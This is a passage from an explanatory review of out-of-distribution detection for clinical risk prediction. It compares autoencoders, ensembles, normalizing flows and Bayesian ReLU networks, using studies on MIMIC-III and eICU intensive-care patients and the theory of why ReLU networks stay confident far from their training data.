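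Even so, reconstruction error often works on tabular data. *Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that the autoencoder is among the strongest unsupervised methods in ADBench, a standard collection of anomaly-detection datasets, even though it tracks the density of the data only indirectly. The method still seems unreliable, because it usually detects some anomalies but gives no warning when it fails to.

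### How wide should the bottleneck be?

If the code had two numbers in the blood pressure example, the autoencoder could copy both features and give every patient an error of zero. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) gives the standard warning that an autoencoder that learns to copy its input is useless for detecting anomalies. The usual precaution is to make the code much shorter than the record.

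Yong and Brintrup doubted that the bottleneck was necessary. They compared narrow codes with wide ones, at least as long as the input, and also tried skip connections, which carry information from encoder to decoder around the bottleneck. On eight small tabular datasets, a plain autoencoder had an average AUROC of 0.819 with a narrow code, 0.833 with a wide one, and 0.872 with a narrow code and skip connections. For VAEs, using a wide code and skip connections together raised the AUROC from 0.795 to 0.883. Evidently these networks had not learned to copy everything, even though they had the capacity to. Yong and Brintrup suggest that nonlinear layers, regularisation and training in small batches all hinder exact copying.

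Averaging the errors of ten autoencoders with a narrow code raised the AUROC from 0.819 to 0.857, so an ensemble can help when the quantity it averages already measures novelty.

A narrow bottleneck doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder will detect unfamiliar inputs either, since the digit autoencoder that Bouman and Heskes fooled had a code of only two numbers. In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) repeated that experiment and lengthened the code to nine numbers. The AUROC for telling other digits from 4, 5 and 7 rose from 0.866 to 0.893. Their explanation is that an autoencoder can fail in two opposite ways, and that changing the width of the bottleneck makes one less likely but the other more likely.

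An autoencoder with too much capacity rebuilds combinations of values that never occurred in its training data. For example, a hospital might have one group of patients whose blood pressure varies while their blood sugar stays normal, and another whose blood sugar varies while their blood pressure stays normal. A linear autoencoder that rebuilds both groups perfectly must also rebuild a patient with extreme values of both, because that record is the sum of two it can already rebuild. A nonlinear autoencoder could in principle keep the groups apart, but ordinary training does not require it to. Yamaç and colleagues found something similar with the digits, where the autoencoder rebuilt a 1 quite well without having trained on any. This is probably the more worrying of the two failures for hospitals, since a new kind of patient may well combine two familiar abnormalities, and an overly flexible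 decoder reproduces such combinations best.

If the code is too small, it keeps what all the familiar groups have in common and loses what is specific to each. The autoencoder then badly distorts data from patients in the training population, which causes false alarms.

Yamaç and colleagues propose a training method that addresses the first failure without examples of anomalies. They disturb each training record slightly, then train the autoencoder to return something close to the original record and at least a set distance from the disturbed one. On a table of heart-rhythm data, the method had an F1 score of 67.7%, compared with 60.0% for the best earlier method. The F1 score balances missed anomalies against false alarms. A second autoencoder, trained in the same way on the codes of the first, raised the score to 70.8%. But they used a validation set containing anomalies to choose which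 version of each network to keep. A hospital that wants to detect an unknown kind of patient has no such set, and might not get the same benefit.

### Yes-or-no features and rare patients

Squared error suits continuous measurements such as blood pressure better than categories. Zadorozhny and colleagues warn that many detectors that model the features do well on continuous data but are not directly suited to discrete data. They advise considering the share of categorical features when choosing a detector.

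Data preparation can make the problem worse. Suppose 1% of patients are on dialysis, recorded as 1 for them and 0 for everyone else. After standardisation, the 1 becomes 9.95. If the code doesn't capture dialysis, the decoder returns roughly the average, and this one feature adds 99 to the patient's squared error. A blood pressure three standard deviations from the average, also reconstructed as the average, would add only 9. Without standardisation, dialysis would add just 0.98. The same patient could therefore rank among the most unusual in the hospital or among the most ordinary, depending on whether the data was standardised.

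Dialysis patients in this example are in-domain, since 1% of the training patients are also on dialysis. An autoencoder can still rebuild them badly, as it can other rare but legitimate patients. Training minimises the average error, and a group that makes up 1% of the data has little effect on that average. If the code is too small to represent every patient accurately, the network can rebuild that group badly with little increase in the average error.

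The rare group may also be the one the risk model is meant to identify. Zadorozhny and colleagues point out that when one outcome is uncommon, a detector can mistakenly flag new patients who will have it. Death is the rarer outcome in the Boston data, and patients close to death often have extreme readings. Zadorozhny and colleagues advise checking how each detector scores the rarer class. Training separate detectors on survivors and on patients who died would require a hospital to know a new patient's outcome before choosing which detector to use.

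When an autoencoder flags a patient, staff can look up the features it rebuilt worst. Zadorozhny and colleagues count this among its advantages. It helps most when a single feature stands out. For the patient at (2, −2), each pressure contributes exactly half of the error, so staff can trace the problem to the pair but can't tell which reading is wrong.

### When unfamiliar data look too familiar

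A more direct alternative to reconstruction error is to estimate the probability density of the training data and flag records where it is low. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed that this can fail on images. The study trained a normalizing flow on photographs of animals and vehicles. A normalizing flow is a network that reversibly transforms data into a simple normal distribution, which lets it compute an exact likelihood. The flow assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to new photographs of animals and vehicles. The house numbers averaged 2.39 bits per dimension and the new photographs 3.46, where lower means more likely. VAEs and a third type of generative model also gave the house numbers higher likelihoods. A flow trained on house numbers, however, correctly gave the animal and vehicle photographs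 lower likelihoods.

The asymmetry is a clue to the cause. A normal distribution has its highest density at its centre, so a foreign group that clusters near the centre can have a higher average density than the training data themselves, which are more spread out. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, work this out for two normal distributions with *d* independent features. If the training data have standard deviation *σ*_P in every feature and the foreign data have *σ*_Q, the foreign data get the higher average log-likelihood whenever

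(distance between the two averages)² < *d* (*σ*_P² − *σ*_Q²)

With 100 features and standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, the right-hand side is 75. The foreign group's average can therefore lie almost 8.7 standard deviations from the familiar group's, and a perfect model of the training data will still assign the foreign group a higher likelihood. PPCA scores patients by the density of a normal distribution, so it can make the same mistake. It would score a group of unusually stable patients, all close to average, as more familiar than the patients it was trained on.

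Reconstruction error can fail in a similar way, because simple inputs are easy to rebuild. Yamaç and colleagues trained a VAE on sharp photographs and found that it rebuilt heavily blurred ones better, with about a ninth of the squared error. Using reconstruction error to detect blur gave an AUROC of 0.133. Missing values in patient records may have a similar effect. Ulmer and colleagues replaced them with the average, which becomes 0 after standardisation and should be the easiest value to rebuild. A record with many missing values could therefore have a low error in the affected features, although the features that count measurements would still show that values were missing.

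According to Kim and colleagues, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, traced the failure in flows to strong correlations between neighbouring pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried two tabular datasets, where foreign records got lower likelihoods on average, but their likelihoods overlapped heavily with those of familiar records. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) lists remedies that researchers have since proposed for images, such as comparing likelihoods from two models, or flagging inputs that are not typical of the training data even if their likelihood is high.

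These remedies may be unnecessary for tabular data. Kim and colleagues tested a flow on all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, where its average AUROC of 0.858 was the best of 14 methods; PCA averaged 0.772. The flow scored below 0.5 on only one dataset (0.465), as did eight of the other 13 methods. Kim and colleagues count a result as a failure of likelihood only if most other methods do clearly better, and no dataset met that definition. The definition is lenient because it excludes poor results on datasets where the other methods also do poorly, but the AUROCs themselves support the same conclusion. Simple likelihood also outperformed the typicality test, one of the remedies designed for images, on tabular data.

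Their explanation is that most tables have fewer than 100 features, and that these are less correlated than pixels. The evidence for the first part is incomplete. Compressing images from 1,024 components to 30 raised the AUROC for one of the inverted pairs from 0.084 to 0.349, which is still worse than guessing. For the second part, they estimated how many dimensions each dataset really varies in, as a share of its pixel values or features. This share was at most 2% for images and much higher for most tables. It was below half for 82% of the 28 tables on which the flow did not come first or second.

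This is less reassuring for intensive care than for tables in general. Meijerink and colleagues' records have 42 features for each clinical variable, which gives them more features than most of these tables, and many of those features repeat one another. Having many features does not necessarily make the flow fail, since it still had an AUROC of 0.875 on a table with 1,555. Strong correlation between features may be the greater risk. Kim and colleagues exclude genetic data from their conclusion because its many highly correlated features make it too different from ordinary tables, and the intensive-care records seem to fall somewhere between genetic data and ordinary tables.

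## What happened when both were tested on intensive-care patients?

The finding that ensembles mostly miss unfamiliar patients, while autoencoders do somewhat better, comes from two closely related studies. The first, *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction in Medical Settings* (Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti, 2020), dates from April 2020, and the researchers later revised it under a slightly different title. Ulmer and colleagues presented the second that December at a workshop on machine learning for health. Meijerink and Cinà worked on both studies, and they, Tonutti and Ulmer were all at Pacmed, an Amsterdam company that develops AI for hospitals. Pacmed Labs' public repository, *ehr ood detection*, contains the code for both papers.

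The second study therefore extends the first rather than independently replicating it. Both use features computed in the same way from the same Boston patients, so a mistake in that step could affect both. However, the second study's findings were less favorable to autoencoders than the first's, so the group does not seem to have been protecting its earlier result.

### Thirteen withheld groups

Meijerink and colleagues started with 61,532 intensive-care stays. They kept adults who spent at least 48 hours in the unit and dropped admissions with several intensive-care transfers, which left 21,139 stays, about a third. The results therefore do not cover patients who died or left the unit within 48 hours.

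They withheld 13 groups of these patients, one at a time. The table lists these groups, plus newborns, a group Ulmer and colleagues added later. The last two columns, from the second study, give the share of features whose averages differed significantly between each group and the remaining patients.

| Withheld group | Stays in MIMIC-III | Death rate | Differing features, MIMIC-III | Differing features, eICU |
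|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency or urgent admission | 18,299 | 14.8% | 59% | 62% |
| Elective admission | 2,840 | 3.4% | 64% | 81% |
| White | 15,043 | 12.9% | 33% | 52% |
| Black | 2,016 | 9.2% | 51% | 52% |
| Hispanic | 679 | 8.1% | – | – |
| Asian | 492 | 13.8% | – | – |
| Male | 11,629 | 13.0% | 30% | 50% |
| Female | 9,510 | 13.5% | 31% | 50% |
| Acute renal failure | 4,275 | 21.7% | 57% | 75% |
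| Hypertension with complications | 2,274 | 15.1% | 51% | 39% |
| Thyroid disorders | 1,729 | 13.5% | 39% | 39% |
| Epilepsy or convulsions | 965 | 15.3% | 40% | 60% |
| Pancreatic disorders | 319 | 14.1% | – | – |
| Newborns | – | – | 70% | – |

Meijerink and colleagues used the five diagnoses to imitate an illness that the hospital had never treated. Patients with these diagnoses probably differ less from the other patients than people with a new illness would, because hospitals assign the codes at the end of a stay and one patient can have many. Someone with a thyroid code, for example, may be in intensive care after heart surgery, with readings much like those of any other heart patient.

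The first study's ensembles were the five neural networks and the five bootstrapped logistic regressions described earlier. The revised version added MC dropout. All three methods used predictive entropy as the novelty score. The variational autoencoder (VAE) used reconstruction error, averaged over ten randomly drawn codes per patient.

Class weighting also affects how to read the entropy scores. Only 13% of patients died, so an ordinary network can do fairly well by predicting survival for nearly everyone. To counter this, Meijerink and colleagues multiplied the penalty for errors on patients who died by the ratio of survivors to deaths, about 6.6 in a typical batch. Ideally, the trained network's predicted odds of death are then 6.6 times the real odds for every patient. A patient with the average real risk of 13% gets an output of about 0.5, where entropy peaks. The highest novelty scores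 therefore go to patients of average risk, and a new group can score low just because its patients are much healthier or much sicker than usual.

### A small but consistent lead for the autoencoder

The VAE had an AUROC above 0.5 for every withheld group. The deep ensemble and the logistic regressions did best on emergency admissions, but they gave elective admissions lower novelty scores than familiar patients. Their AUROCs for the other groups were close to 0.5.

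An AUROC just above 0.5 means little for any single group. The smallest group had 319 stays, which were compared against about 3,200 test patients. At that size, chance alone can shift an AUROC of 0.5 by about 0.03 in either direction. Chance is a less likely explanation for all 13 groups scoring above 0.5, even though the groups overlap.

The pairs of opposite groups are more informative. The VAE tended to give higher scores to women after training on men, and to men after training on women. The same happened with elective and emergency admissions. A score that measured only how ill patients were would rank the sicker group higher whichever group was missing from the training data, so the VAE must have responded, however weakly, to what it had been trained on.

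The ensembles' results on admission type seem to reflect how ill the patients were, and may not reflect unfamiliarity at all. Elective patients rarely die, so a model trained on emergency patients gives most of them a risk near zero, where entropy is low. Severity may also explain the reverse run, since emergency patients are sicker and a model trained on elective patients gives fewer of them a risk near zero.

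Patients with acute renal failure complicate this explanation, because they had the highest death rate of any group, yet the ensembles' AUROC for flagging them was close to 0.5. Class weighting could be the reason, since it puts patients of average risk at the peak of the entropy curve. Sicker patients then lie past the peak and do not necessarily have higher entropy.

Results for the five withheld diagnoses followed the general pattern, with the VAE scoring above 0.5 and the ensembles close to 0.5. The ensembles' failure here is serious because detecting new diseases is one of the main reasons a hospital would want a detector.

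The methods differed more clearly in the feature-scaling test. The VAE's novelty scores rose on average for the altered records, while the ensembles' uncertainty was lower for them than for the originals.

Meijerink and colleagues regard the ensembles' tendency to generalise as both a strength and a limitation. If a model has learned that risk rises with body temperature, they consider it reasonable for the model to predict an extremely high risk when a record gives a temperature of 100 °C, even though no patient can have that temperature. For detecting out-of-domain patients, this tendency can only be a limitation, because the confident prediction hides an obvious error in the record.

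### One recommendation for each use

Meijerink and colleagues also checked whether each score could be used to pick out predictions worth discarding. They removed ordinary test patients in order of novelty score, highest first, and recalculated how well the model ranked the remaining patients by risk of death. With class weighting, removing patients by entropy improved the ranking, more so for ensembles than for single models. Removing patients by VAE error made the ranking slightly worse, probably because patients with unusual records include the extremely ill, whose deaths are among the easiest to predict.

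When 20% of predictions were discarded, an ensemble was only a little better than a single network, and Meijerink and colleagues doubt that anyone would discard more than that in practice.

The researchers recommended different methods for different uses. They prefer an ensemble for software that has to sort patients into two classes and pass the doubtful ones to a doctor. They prefer a novelty detector such as the VAE when doctors use the predicted risk itself, because a 50% risk can be an accurate and useful prediction that shouldn't be discarded. They accept that such a detector may underestimate the model's ability to generalise, and say its value is hard to quantify without a real-world trial that tracks patient outcomes and users' trust.

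However, the first study used predictive entropy, which does not isolate disagreement among an ensemble's models. The second study tested that disagreement, which was supposed to reveal unfamiliar patients.

### More methods and a second database

Ulmer and colleagues kept the Boston patients and added 38,072 stays from eICU, each from a different patient. The death rate in the added group was 12.53%. They used only the 14 clinical variables that both databases record, which together yield the 588 features: three blood pressures, four parts of a coma scale, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, blood sugar, blood pH, oxygen saturation and the share of oxygen in the air the patient breathes.

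The list helps to explain why some groups are hard to detect. It does not include sex, height or weight, so a detector trained on men can distinguish women only by vital signs and a few other readings. It also lacks a measure of thyroid function. For such groups, an AUROC near 0.5 may be close to the best any method could achieve with these data.

The study tested eight kinds of classifier: a single network, a recalibrated version of it, logistic regression, MC dropout, Bayes-by-Backprop, and deep, bootstrapped and anchored ensembles. For the last five, Ulmer and colleagues calculated the standard deviation and mutual information as well as predictive entropy. They compared the classifiers with an autoencoder and probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA). They also tried Gaussian processes, whose uncertainty usually grows with distance from the training data, but these did not scale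 to a dataset of this size.

The eight classifiers do not provide eight separate pieces of evidence, because the recalibration used cannot change a given network's AUROC as a detector. Ulmer and colleagues describe it as temperature scaling, which divides the input to the network's final step by a constant. This moves every predicted risk towards 0.5 or every one away from it, but leaves the patients in the same order of confidence.

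Ulmer and colleagues tuned their models more thoroughly than the first study had. They tried 40 random configurations each for the autoencoder, the single network and MC dropout, and 60 for Bayes-by-Backprop. The ensembles reused the single network's best settings, which for the Boston data included a fairly small size of 30 hidden units. Poor tuning is therefore less likely to explain the results, although the settings that suit one network may not be the ones that lead several networks to give different predictions.

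### Confidence that grows with corruption

For the scaling test, Ulmer and colleagues multiplied each of 100 random features by factors of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. A good detector should recognise the altered records more easily as the factor grows.

For most of the classifiers, AUROCs instead fell as the factor rose and ended far below 0.5. This happened on both databases and with every score, including predictive entropy, standard deviation and mutual information. If a hospital's software multiplied a reading by 1,000, these models would tend to make more confident predictions for the corrupted record than for the correct one, and their members' predictions would tend to differ less.

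The autoencoder and PPCA did well, but the larger factors make the test very easy for them. If a patient's standardised value for the chosen feature is 0.5, multiplying it by 10,000 gives 5,000. An autoencoder that returned the average for this feature would make a squared error of 25 million on it alone, compared with a total of about 588 for returning the average for all 588 features of a typical record. It would miss the altered value only if it reconstructed it almost exactly. A good result here therefore shows little more than that reconstruction error can detect values far outside the normal range.

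Two classifiers, Bayes-by-Backprop and the anchored ensemble, also performed well under scaling. Ulmer and colleagues were surprised by both results and recommend neither classifier, though the case against Bayes-by-Backprop is much stronger.

Despite its success as a detector, Bayes-by-Backprop predicted deaths too poorly for a hospital to use. When it ranked ordinary patients by risk of death, its AUROC was 0.628 on the Boston data and 0.611 on eICU, compared with 0.847 and 0.842 for a single network. Its results also varied greatly between training runs. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that the distribution it assumes for the weights before training, a mixture of two normal distributions, is too simple for so many features. They attribute its success as a detector to this underfitting. None of the networks sampled from it has learned the task properly, so their predictions differ, including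 those for unusual patients.

The anchored ensemble lost very little accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.837 on the Boston data and 0.832 on eICU, compared with 0.847 for the ordinary ensemble on both. Ulmer and colleagues think that pulling each member towards its own anchor keeps the members from settling on the same solution. On artificial data with two features, they found that anchoring widened the regions of high uncertainty. They distrust it because it was inconsistent, doing comparatively well under scaling but not across the other tests. This seems a fair reason not to rely on the anchored ensemble, but the idea behind it may still be sound.

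### Most adult groups go undetected

In the withheld-group tests, Ulmer and colleagues report that the models could distinguish newborns from familiar patients, but none of the other groups in either database. Even the autoencoder and PPCA failed on these groups, though going by the first study they should have performed best.

Newborns are an easy case because a heart rate that is normal for them would be alarming in an adult at rest. Hospitals also already know a patient's age without using a neural network. Ulmer and colleagues could run the newborn test only on the Boston data, because eICU had too few newborns who met their criteria.

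The share of differing features is evidently a poor guide to how detectable a group is. Newborns had the highest share in the Boston data, at 70%. In eICU, the share was higher for elective admissions (81%) and patients with acute renal failure (75%), yet the models failed to detect either group.

With this many patients, a feature can differ significantly between elective patients and everyone else but barely help to tell them apart. About 6,500 of the 38,072 eICU stays were elective. Suppose the two groups' averages on some feature differ by a tenth of a standard deviation. That difference is about seven times its standard error, so any significance test will detect it, but ranking patients by that feature alone gives an AUROC of only about 0.53. Hundreds of such features might be useful together if they were independent, but most of the 588 repeat one another.

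Ulmer and colleagues likewise suspect that these groups overlap too much with the other patients. They add that which features differ may matter more than how many do, since a model probably learns to weight some features more than others. They hope that more powerful models of the patient data will do better.

Ulmer and colleagues report that the density-based detectors, the autoencoder and PPCA, struggled with many patient groups but did not fail "as spectacularly" as the classifiers. They give elective admissions as an example. The ensembles in the first study had also given these patients lower novelty scores than familiar patients.

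The results for emergency admissions are harder to explain. In the first study, ensembles detected this group better than any other. In the second, which used the same Boston patients, they barely matched random guessing, and they also predicted deaths less accurately for this group than for patients in general. The studies used different features and network sizes, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. If such changes can turn an ensemble's best result into a failure, the first study's result is not a sound reason to trust ensembles with emergency patients.

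The eICU results do not settle the question, because "emergency admissions" covers a very different group there. Emergency and urgent admissions make up 87% of the Boston stays but under 3% of the eICU stays. Another 17% of eICU stays are elective, so about four in five belong to neither group. Withholding "emergency admissions" therefore removes most of the Boston intensive-care patients but only a small and possibly unusual minority of those in eICU.

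### Patients from other hospitals

The last test used each database in turn as the out-of-domain group for models trained on the other. The autoencoder and PPCA performed best in both cases.

Several classifiers did well in only one direction. Bayes-by-Backprop and the anchored ensemble stood out, while the bootstrapped ensemble and MC dropout improved slightly. According to the paper's text, this happened when the models were trained on the Boston data, but the figure's caption labels the two rows the other way round. Either way, the advantage disappeared when the training and test databases were swapped. Ulmer and colleagues conclude that these successes came from quirks of the training data and the weights the models happened to learn. Testing both directions was valuable because a study that tried only the favourable one might have recommended anchored ensembles.

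The autoencoder may have detected different charting habits more than a different kind of patient, since one in six of the 588 features is a count of measurements. Azizmalayeri's (2026) thesis on clinical prediction models, *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, likewise lists institutional practices and data-collection procedures as sources of shift, alongside the patients themselves. Most of the classifiers also predicted deaths about as well on the other database as on their own, so the risk model generally still worked for the patients whom the autoencoder flagged as foreign.

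### How much of the first result survives

The second study considerably strengthens the first study's criticism of ensembles. Ensembles failed with more than one score, database and way of building them, and measures of disagreement did not fix the problem. The study's support for autoencoders is much weaker. Autoencoders still did better than most classifiers on scaled features and on patients from other hospitals, but they no longer worked as detectors for most withheld groups of adults.

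The studies may disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they applied different standards. Meijerink and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a sign that the VAE had detected a difference, and wrote that the withheld patients were "at least slightly" different. Ulmer and colleagues wanted reliable detection. A detector with an AUROC of 0.55 on every group would meet only the first standard. It would be nearly useless in practice, since it would score a familiar patient as more novel than an unfamiliar one in 45% of pairs.

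The two autoencoders were also very different, which makes a direct comparison difficult. The first study's VAE compressed 714 features into a code of 500 numbers. With so little compression, it could in principle reconstruct many combinations of values that no training patient had. It had no hidden layers, because adding them made training unstable, so it was close to a linear method and poorly suited to nonlinear relationships between features. The second study's autoencoder had a hidden layer of 75 or 100 units and a code of only 15 numbers.

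Only the first design scored above 0.5 on every group, although the second looks like the better detector on paper. The wide code may have done less harm than expected. The penalty in a VAE's training can leave many of the code's numbers carrying almost no information, so the effective code may have been much shorter than 500. Wide codes also did no harm on average in Yong and Brintrup's experiments on small tables. Neither intensive-care study varied the autoencoder's design while holding the patients and features fixed, so the results cannot show whether a better autoencoder would have found the groups that these two missed.

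Ulmer and colleagues' feature-by-feature tests also do not show how well any detector could have separated the withheld patients from the familiar ones. One could estimate this by training a classifier on patients from both groups, labeled by group, and testing it on new patients from each. If that classifier had an AUROC of 0.6, a detector with 0.55 would be doing about as well as possible, but if it had 0.95, the same detector would be missing most of the available signal. Because the feature-by-feature tests cannot distinguish these cases, a poor result on women or thyroid patients is much weaker evidence against a detector than a poor result on badly corrupted data.

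## Why do ensembles stay confident far from the training data?

When Ulmer and colleagues multiplied one of a patient's readings by 10,000, most classifiers became more confident about the corrupted record than about the original. Ulmer and Cinà, two of the researchers, then studied how neural networks extrapolate to find the cause. They proved that, under certain conditions, four widely used uncertainty scores stop changing once a single feature is extreme enough. This explains why larger corruptions were no easier to detect. It doesn't fully explain why the ensembles were confident, because the scores could level off at high uncertainty as well as low.

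### A risk for every point in space

A record with 588 features is a point in a 588-dimensional space, and the training patients occupy a tiny part of it. A classifier still assigns a risk to every point outside that part.

Logistic regression is the simplest example. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total, called the logit, into a risk. If *L* is the logit, the risk is

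*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*L*))

Records with a logit of 0 get a risk of 0.5 and form a flat boundary through the space. The model predicts death on one side and survival on the other, and the further a record lies from the boundary, the closer its risk is to 1 or 0. The calculation doesn't use the record's distance from the training patients. The model therefore makes a very confident prediction for a record far from the boundary, whether it lies there because the patient is obviously dying or because someone typed a blood sugar with three extra zeros.

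A neural network can bend the boundary. Most networks of the kind discussed here consist of ReLU units. For any given record, some of these are above their threshold, or on, and the rest are off. As long as the same units stay on, the whole network reduces to one linear formula:

*L* = *v*₁*x*₁ + … + *v*_D*x*_D + *a*

The coefficients change when a unit switches on or off, so the switching points divide the space into flat-sided regions, each with its own formula.

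Most of these regions contain no patients. A single hidden layer of 30 units has 2³⁰ possible on-off patterns, or about 1.07 billion, and with 588 features practically all of them occur somewhere in the input space. The 21,139 Boston stays could fall into at most 0.002% of the regions. In the other regions, the network applies a formula that was never checked directly against a training patient.

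### From one extreme reading to a fixed risk

If one feature of a record grows without limit while the others stay the same, as in the feature-scaling test, the record moves through the space in a straight line. Each region is convex, so the line can't re-enter a region after leaving it. Because there are only finitely many regions, the record must eventually enter one and stay there.

In that last region, the other features add a constant to the logit, and the growing feature adds its value times a fixed coefficient. Unless that coefficient is zero, the logit tends to plus or minus infinity as the feature grows.

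The conversion from logit to risk then flattens out as the risk approaches 0 or 1. Raising the logit from 0 to 1 increases the risk from 50% to 73%, but raising it from 10 to 11 adds only about 0.003 percentage points. With more than two outcomes, a function called softmax does the conversion, and the probability of the outcome whose logit rises fastest approaches 1, unless another logit rises equally fast.

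Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, had already proved the result for a single network. They showed that, from almost any starting point, the network's confidence in one class approaches 100% as all the features are multiplied by the same growing factor. Their theorem requires that no two classes have identical coefficients in a region, and they can hardly imagine a normally trained network breaking this condition. Temperature scaling, the recalibration method in the intensive-care tests, can't solve the problem, because the rescaled logit still grows without limit.

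ReLU networks are usually confident far from their training data, but some classifiers are not. Hein and colleagues give the example of radial basis function networks, whose units respond to how close an input is to a stored training example. Far from all the examples, every unit's output approaches zero, and with two outcomes the predicted risk returns to about 0.5.

Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, give a short argument for the case where only some features grow. The fixed features contribute a constant to each first-layer unit, and this constant can be added to the unit's bias term. This leaves a smaller network whose inputs all grow, so the theorem of Hein and colleagues applies directly.

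Ulmer and Cinà extend the earlier result to ensembles. Each member has its own weights and therefore its own regions, so members may reach their last region at different distances. Once they all have, each member's risk approaches its own limit. Maximum class probability, variance across members, predictive entropy and mutual information depend only on these risks, so they approach limits too. The same reasoning applies to MC dropout and Bayes-by-Backprop, which also combine the predictions of several ReLU networks.

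### Five members that agree, and one that doesn't

Suppose an ensemble has five members and uses a single standardised reading, *z*. Each member computes the logit *wz* − 1, where *w* is 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. The predicted risk rises with *z* in all five members, but more steeply in some than in others.

| Reading *z* | Members' risks | Average risk | Standard deviation | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
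|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52, 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.035 | 0.693 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.65, 0.69, 0.73, 0.77, 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.055 | 0.586 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.953, 0.971, 0.982, 0.989, 0.993 | 0.978 | 0.015 | 0.108 | 0.005 |
| 20 | all above 0.999999 | above 0.999999 | under 0.00001 | under 0.00001 | under 0.00001 |

Disagreement among the members rises at first, as a detector needs. The standard deviation and mutual information of their predictions are both higher for a patient with a reading of 2 than for one with a reading of 1. At more extreme readings, the members' predicted risks all approach 1 and the disagreement disappears. At *z* = 20, which is almost certainly an error, the ensemble is more confident than it is for any ordinary patient.

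If the middle member's slope is changed from 1.0 to −1.0, its logit at *z* = 20 becomes −21, so its risk is practically 0 while the other four members' risks are practically 1. The average risk is then 0.8 and the predictive entropy is 0.50. Mutual information is also 0.50, because each member has almost no entropy of its own. That is more than sixty times the highest value in the table, so this ensemble would easily flag the record, however large the reading became.

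The theorem holds for both ensembles, but it proves only that the score stops changing, not that it is low. For a single network, the result of Hein and colleagues also determines the final score, because one class gets all the probability. For several networks, the final score depends on how many members predict each class. If every member ends up certain, an ensemble of five has only three possible final entropies: 0 if all members predict the same class, 0.50 if one predicts the other class, and 0.67 if two do.

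Ulmer and Cinà conclude that such models can't reliably detect out-of-domain inputs. This conclusion seems to need the further premise that the ensemble members usually extrapolate in the same direction. Ulmer and Cinà acknowledge this gap and leave open how the level at which uncertainty settles relates to the diversity of the members.

The scaling results on patients support the premise. Scores that measure disagreement mostly fell, so the members must have agreed about most corrupted records, probably because they had learned the same trends from the same patients. If the direction of each member's slope were a coin toss, all five members would agree in only one case out of 16, and most badly corrupted records would have very high mutual information. The theorem doesn't guarantee such agreement, since the coefficients in a distant region can differ from those near the training patients.

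### Does a distribution over the weights help?

A Bayesian network averages over a distribution of weights, so it could include slopes that the five trained members of an ensemble miss. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) show theoretically in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that a normal distribution over the weights fixes a single network's overconfidence, and that a low-compute approximation is enough.

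How much this helps depends on the spread of the slopes. If the slopes in the one-reading example followed a normal distribution instead of taking five fixed values, the average risk would approach the share of positive slopes as *z* grows, because every positive slope leads to a risk of 1 and every negative slope to a risk of 0. With a mean slope of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, that share is 84%, which is a clearly uncertain prediction. The five slopes in the table have a standard deviation of only 0.14. A normal distribution with that spread would have fewer than one negative slope in a trillion, so in practice the model would be as overconfident as before.

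*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) addresses this problem by adding infinitely many ReLU features to the network. In a finite Bayesian ReLU network, the variance of the output grows with the square of the distance from the data. Its standard deviation therefore grows in proportion to distance, as the logit does, so the uncertainty never outgrows the logit. With the added features, the variance grows with the cube of the distance. The standard deviation then grows faster than the logit, and the average predicted risk returns to 0.5 far from the data.

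### How extreme is extreme enough?

The convergence theorem concerns a limit, so it doesn't specify how far a feature must move before the scores settle. Hoffmann and Klein provide some evidence from real patients. They trained networks on scans from 2005 to 2008 to predict the stage of Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan and its date. They then tested the networks on later scans from the same study, so the dates were well outside the training range.

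An ordinary network's calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.10 on new scans from the training years, but 0.52 on scans from 2016–2022 and 0.55 on scans from 2023–2025. The network was apparently badly overconfident on scans taken just a decade or so after its training data. Placing a normal distribution over the last layer's weights lowered the two later errors to 0.38 and 0.34, still well above 0.10.

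These figures are rough because the later test sets had only 92 and 11 observations. The participants' brains had also aged, so more than the date had changed. Hoffmann and Klein also used a small amount of later data to choose how widely the weights could vary, which a hospital can't do for a shift it hasn't seen yet.

### Two crescents and the limits of the proof

Ulmer and Cinà illustrated their theorem with artificial data that had only two features, so they could plot the uncertainty at every point. The 500 training points formed two interlocking crescents, known as half-moons, one for each class. A single network was uncertain in a narrow band along its decision boundary. On either side, its confidence was constant over large areas that stretched far beyond the crescents.

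The band also continued into empty space, where the network's uncertainty kept changing from point to point. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about points that move parallel to one of the axes. Such a point eventually moves away from a diagonal boundary. It would never move away from a boundary parallel to the same axis, but the growing feature's coefficient is zero there, and the theorem assumes that no coefficient is zero. About 6.3% of the points in one plot violated this assumption, all of them in a single region.

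If the coefficient were zero, the score would still settle as that one feature grows, because the member's risk would no longer depend on the feature. But the risk could settle at 0.5 instead of 0 or 1, so the assumption that the coefficient is nonzero affects how confident the network ends up.

Mutual information looked better than the other scores. It was lowest around the training points, as it should be, but with MC dropout it was also low in a tube-shaped area with no data. An ordinary ensemble reduced this problem, and an anchored ensemble, which encourages its members to differ, almost eliminated it. This fits the example of the dissenting member, although we can't tell from a few plots of a two-feature problem how often members would disagree about patients.

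For real records, the theorem has narrower limits than its conclusion suggests:

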